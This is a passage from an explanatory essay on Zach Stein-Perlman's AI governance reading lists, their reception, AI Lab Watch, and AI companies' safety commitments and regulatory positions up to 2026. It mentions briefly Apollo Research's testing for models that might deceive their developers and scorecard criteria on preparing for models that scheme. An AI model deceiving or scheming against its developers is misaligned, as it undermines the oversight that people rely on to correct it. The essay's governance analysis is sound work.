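| Windfall clause, watermarking, bug bounties | Listed | Absent |

Stein-Perlman now cited Schuett and colleagues' paper, then about 17 months old, near the end of his post as "an old list". His own choices differ from the paper's results in places, though he didn't say he thought less of it. The survey ranked military-grade security 25th and taking as much care with internal use as with external use 45th, while the post covers security first and the risks of internal use second.

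Stein-Perlman was more willing to commit himself than in 2023, but he had doubts about two items. He thought preventing misuse might not be worthwhile because misuse "has positive second-order effects". He didn't explain this, but presumably meant that visible harm makes people take AI risk more seriously. He also thought outside review might achieve little if only one company did it. Separately, he hesitated to recommend that responsible companies make external whistleblowing easier, because some ways of doing so have serious downsides and the benefits are smaller at such companies.

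The post explains what to prioritise better than the list did, but it gives less evidence. It says a company should accept a 75 per cent slowdown but gives little argument for that figure. Stein-Perlman wrote that almost none of the post was original.

### What companies had adopted and dropped by late 2026

Outside review has moved towards his proposal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they might deceive their developers, had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release come too late for some of the worst risks, which may arise while a company uses a model internally. Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. But in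 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely give only their broadest conclusions about risk, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo, METR and two other organisations in November. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the pilot fell far short of the promised access, partly because assessors couldn't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

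But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Its original safety policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, had committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. An executive explained that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic still acted unilaterally that November, delaying its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

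## Who used the lists, and what replaced them?

The lists got a modest response on the forums where Stein-Perlman posted them. By March 2026 the policy list had 60 points on the EA Forum and the company list had 28, according to his profile there. Scores come from readers' votes, with established users' votes counting for more, so they are only a rough measure of how many people found a post worthwhile. For comparison, his post linking to Schuett and colleagues' survey had 68 points, and his post about the open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had 220.

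On LessWrong, the policy list had 24 points and seven comments in April 2025, and the slowing list had 47 points and three comments in June 2026. Both were easier to find than one would expect from these numbers. In 2025, the policy list came first on LessWrong's topic page for AI governance, directly above a post with 679 points. The slowing list was fourth on the page about slowing AI. The order probably reflects readers' votes on how relevant each post is to the topic.

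LessWrong also tracks which posts on the two forums link to a given post. For *AI policy ideas* it found six. Three are Stein-Perlman's own, two are copies of the same AI Impacts newsletter, and the last is somebody else's summary of the White House's AI Bill of Rights. The count misses everything outside the two forums, including any syllabus, paper or internal document that drew on the list.

Some readers helped build the policy list. Stein-Perlman thanked Jakub Kraus and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for sources. The final version also includes five sources that readers suggested in the comments, though he already had one of them. The company list drew less discussion. The latest comments under it, from April and June 2026, are semi-automated notices from The Unjournal about its evaluation of the Schuett survey.

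### What readers said

In November 2023 Stein-Perlman asked whether his reading lists were "actually helpful to anyone". "I almost never know who uses them," he wrote in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Quick takes*, his thread of short posts on the EA Forum. Will Aldred, another forum user, answered that the policy and company lists had helped him. He had read or skimmed everything on them that was new to him, maybe half the items, and thought this was probably a better use of his time than what he would have done otherwise. He had recommended the policy list to three or four people. He guessed that the lists had been very helpful to a few people rather than fairly helpful to many, and that this was the right aim.

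This is the most specific evidence of use, but it comes from one person, and only because Stein-Perlman asked.

Aldred's guess fits Stein-Perlman's earlier reply to Geoffrey Miller, who had wanted at most 8,000 words of reading for busy people. Stein-Perlman said he was not trying to make people more likely to read the company list, because it was worth only some people's time. The scores slightly support Miller's view. In July 2023 Stein-Perlman posted a selection of his favourite AI governance research of the year so far, which scored 81 points on the EA Forum, more than either reading list. On LessWrong it scored about the same as the policy list.

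In the same November thread, Stein-Perlman roughly estimated how much time a reading list could save a newcomer. He first guessed that somebody with basic knowledge of AI risk could read everything important on AI policy, from an existential-risk point of view, in 100 hours. He then realised that he was imagining an expert relearning the subject, and guessed that a real newcomer would need 300 hours, or 200 with a good reading list and 150 with a great one. The commenter Michael Townsend doubted the original 100 hours, because he had read for much longer than that and still regularly came across new work he found insightful, but he too said he would value a reading list.

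Stein-Perlman planned to spend part of that December making standard lists for four fields: AI policy, corporate governance of AI, forecasting, and macrostrategy (big-picture questions about how AI could affect humanity's future). He thought he could make a decent list in a day and a good one in a week. His EA Forum profile has only one reading list from that month, on AI governance and China, with 14 points. In October 2024 he posted a LessWrong reading list on the governance of AI companies, one of the four fields he had planned to cover.

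### Weaknesses, and a fuller alternative

Readers can't check some of the entries. The policy list includes "Various private lists and works in progress", and the company list cites a private literature review from 2021 and an unpublished piece by Michael Aird on publication norms. These entries were useful only to colleagues who could ask for the documents. Stein-Perlman also planned to consult a private database for his standard lists, along with the reading lists that two research groups, GovAI and IAPS, gave to new fellows and staff. Well-connected people may therefore have had better lists than the public ones.

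Stein-Perlman didn't summarise the sources, and he hadn't read many of them, so a newcomer has to judge most entries by their titles. The slowing list is probably also biased, as he suspected, towards writers who are optimistic about slowing AI.

The lists also aged quickly. In November 2023 Stein-Perlman expected any new reading list to be out of date in six months. By that standard, the company and policy lists, which he last revised in July 2023, were out of date by January 2024. He left himself notes under the policy list on about twenty more sources or groups of sources to consider, including a Carnegie proposal for a national registry of large AI models. He also left a reminder to work out what the "See also" section was for.

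Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, is a better place to start for understanding the field. Maas explains how he selected the literature and what the review's limits are, and he covers research that clarifies the problem before turning to options and proposals. In his lists, Stein-Perlman mostly assumes that the reader already knows why advanced AI might be dangerous. Maas also wanted to make the field more accessible and distinguish its different strands, which a list of links can't do. Stein-Perlman called the review "excellent" in both the policy list and the company list.

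But the review is no more current than the lists, and it is less convenient for someone who already knows the field and wants to find, say, the papers on auditing.

### From ideas to what companies do

On 4 July 2023, while he was still updating the lists, Stein-Perlman published a different kind of collection, "AI labs' statements on governance". It quotes leading AI companies and their executives on policy, regulation and standards, mainly where these relate to safety. The version that AI Impacts (2023) published on its wiki shows how much regulation OpenAI was willing to discuss that May, when it wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, able to inspect systems and require audits.

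In the same month, Sam Altman told the US Senate that if he could make the rules himself, he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke those licences. He would also require models to pass specific safety tests before deployment and bring in independent auditors. He didn't support a six-month pause, because he thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed waiting period. Stein-Perlman mostly quoted him without comment, but noted in brackets that Altman had given identical written answers to two different questions.

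In April 2024 Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website where he scored AI companies on what they were doing about safety. He weighted the criteria by their importance and by how much they revealed about a company. On the later version of the scorecard, no company scored above 8 per cent for preparing for models that might scheme against their developers, or above 5 per cent for preparing to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers.

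Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights as largely judgement calls. When he announced the later version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader called it silly to give percentages "based on guesswork" and asked what a score of 50 per cent would mean. Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about the numbers either, but he thought they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers defended them as a way to find the interesting parts of a very large amount of text, which is probably their best use.

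The site also had a page that tracked companies' commitments. In *AI companies' commitments*, from May 2024, Stein-Perlman argued that a company that identifies a good action should announce it and, where relevant, show that it is doing it. He had given almost the same advice under planning in the 2023 company list, but now he was also recording the promises. In June 2024 he replaced the collection of statements with a page on companies' policy advocacy, which also covers what they did about particular bills.

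### Where companies stood on regulation in September 2025

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman published a summary based on the advocacy page. He wrote that strong regulation was not under serious consideration and that every US frontier AI company opposed it to some degree. In his view, weaker safety rules had a better chance, companies disagreed about them, and the main test so far had been SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the bill would have required AI developers to commission independent audits and report safety incidents, with substantial fines for failing to comply.

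SB 53, which the California legislature passed in September 2025, was lighter and dealt mainly with safety reporting. Stein-Perlman also covered federal preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws. He found these positions:

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Neutral on the final version | Supported | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Supported |
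| Google | Opposed unless amended | None listed | Supported, with light federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed, registering "Concerns" | Mildly positive after it passed | Supported |
| xAI | Elon Musk endorsed it | None listed | None listed |

For New York's RAISE Act, another 2025 safety bill, he mostly had the positions of trade groups. Three groups that represent various combinations of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, also criticized it. A trade group's opposition is weaker evidence of a company's view than the company's own letter, since the company may disagree with the group or care little about the bill.

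Other accounts support most of the table. Pluribus News reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047 while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* confirms that Anthropic endorsed SB 53. It also reports that a Meta spokesperson said the company supported regulation that balances safeguards with innovation, and called SB 53 "a step in that direction" with room for improvement. Stein-Perlman quoted this as a step in "[the right] direction", which is a fair paraphrase but sounds slightly warmer.

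The main disagreement is over Anthropic's position on SB 1047. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written by a supporter of the bill, Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version but supported the bill after legislators took its feedback into account. Stein-Perlman thought many people had misread the company's letter to the governor. Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous. He argued that someone who considers a bill only slightly better than nothing might reasonably prefer to wait for a better one, as the governor did. The letter's wording supports Stein-Perlman's reading, because it favours the bill without asking the governor to sign it, though "neutral" perhaps understates how favourable it is.

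OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. Altman asked for licences and independent audits in 2023, and a year later the company opposed a state bill that included audits. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman was speaking to the US Senate about national rules, and a company can want federal regulation but object to a state law. In its written comments of June 2023, OpenAI also supported licensing only for future generations of the most capable models. But Stein-Perlman found that when AI companies proposed policies themselves, they generally asked for investment in infrastructure, government use of AI and a lack of regulation, and sometimes for export controls. He considered Anthropic's proposals better for safety than the others', though they didn't include real regulation either.

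Stein-Perlman was much harsher than in the reading lists, and called OpenAI's letter against SB 53 "wrong/deceitful". In it, OpenAI asked California to count a company as complying with state rules if it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or worked with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. He also had the impression that companies opposed regulation more strongly in private than in public, which may well be true but can't be confirmed from public records.

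Companies have put more money into influencing policy. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the clients with the largest increases. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues had grown by nearly 170 per cent in three years. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on SB 53 and preemption, so these totals can't show which side the lobbying favored overall.

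Stein-Perlman thought the 2025 bills SB 53 and the RAISE Act were too weak to make a noticeable difference. But experts he trusted were more optimistic, so he concluded that the bills would be "substantially good (for reasons I don't really understand)". He was honest about this, but he gave readers no argument to assess.

His advice to donors was consistent with the experts' view. In December 2025 he named Alex Bores's campaign for Congress as his favourite opportunity and said he also liked Scott Wiener's. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, and Wiener had written both California bills.

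### After AI Lab Watch

In September 2025 Stein-Perlman announced on AI Lab Watch that he was no longer maintaining the site, though he might return to it or hand it to someone else. Nine months later, the newsletter directory Reletter still listed his September summary as the latest issue of *AI Lab Watch*. By then he was researching where donors could do the most good.

Stein-Perlman had half expected someone else to take over part of this work. In the 2024 discussion of *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he said that to attract wide attention, a scorecard would need to be simpler and less focused on existential risk, with criteria that more people could accept. Recognised experts would need to do the scoring, and a credible organisation would need to at least endorse it. He predicted that someone would soon fill this niche "pretty well".

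The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes fairly close. It gives companies letter grades. In July 2026, Anthropic came first with only a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models improved.

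Unlike the 2023 company list, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) addresses its advice to particular companies. For instance, it recommends that Anthropic restore the commitment to pause that the company dropped in February and replace its qualitative risk thresholds with numerical ones.
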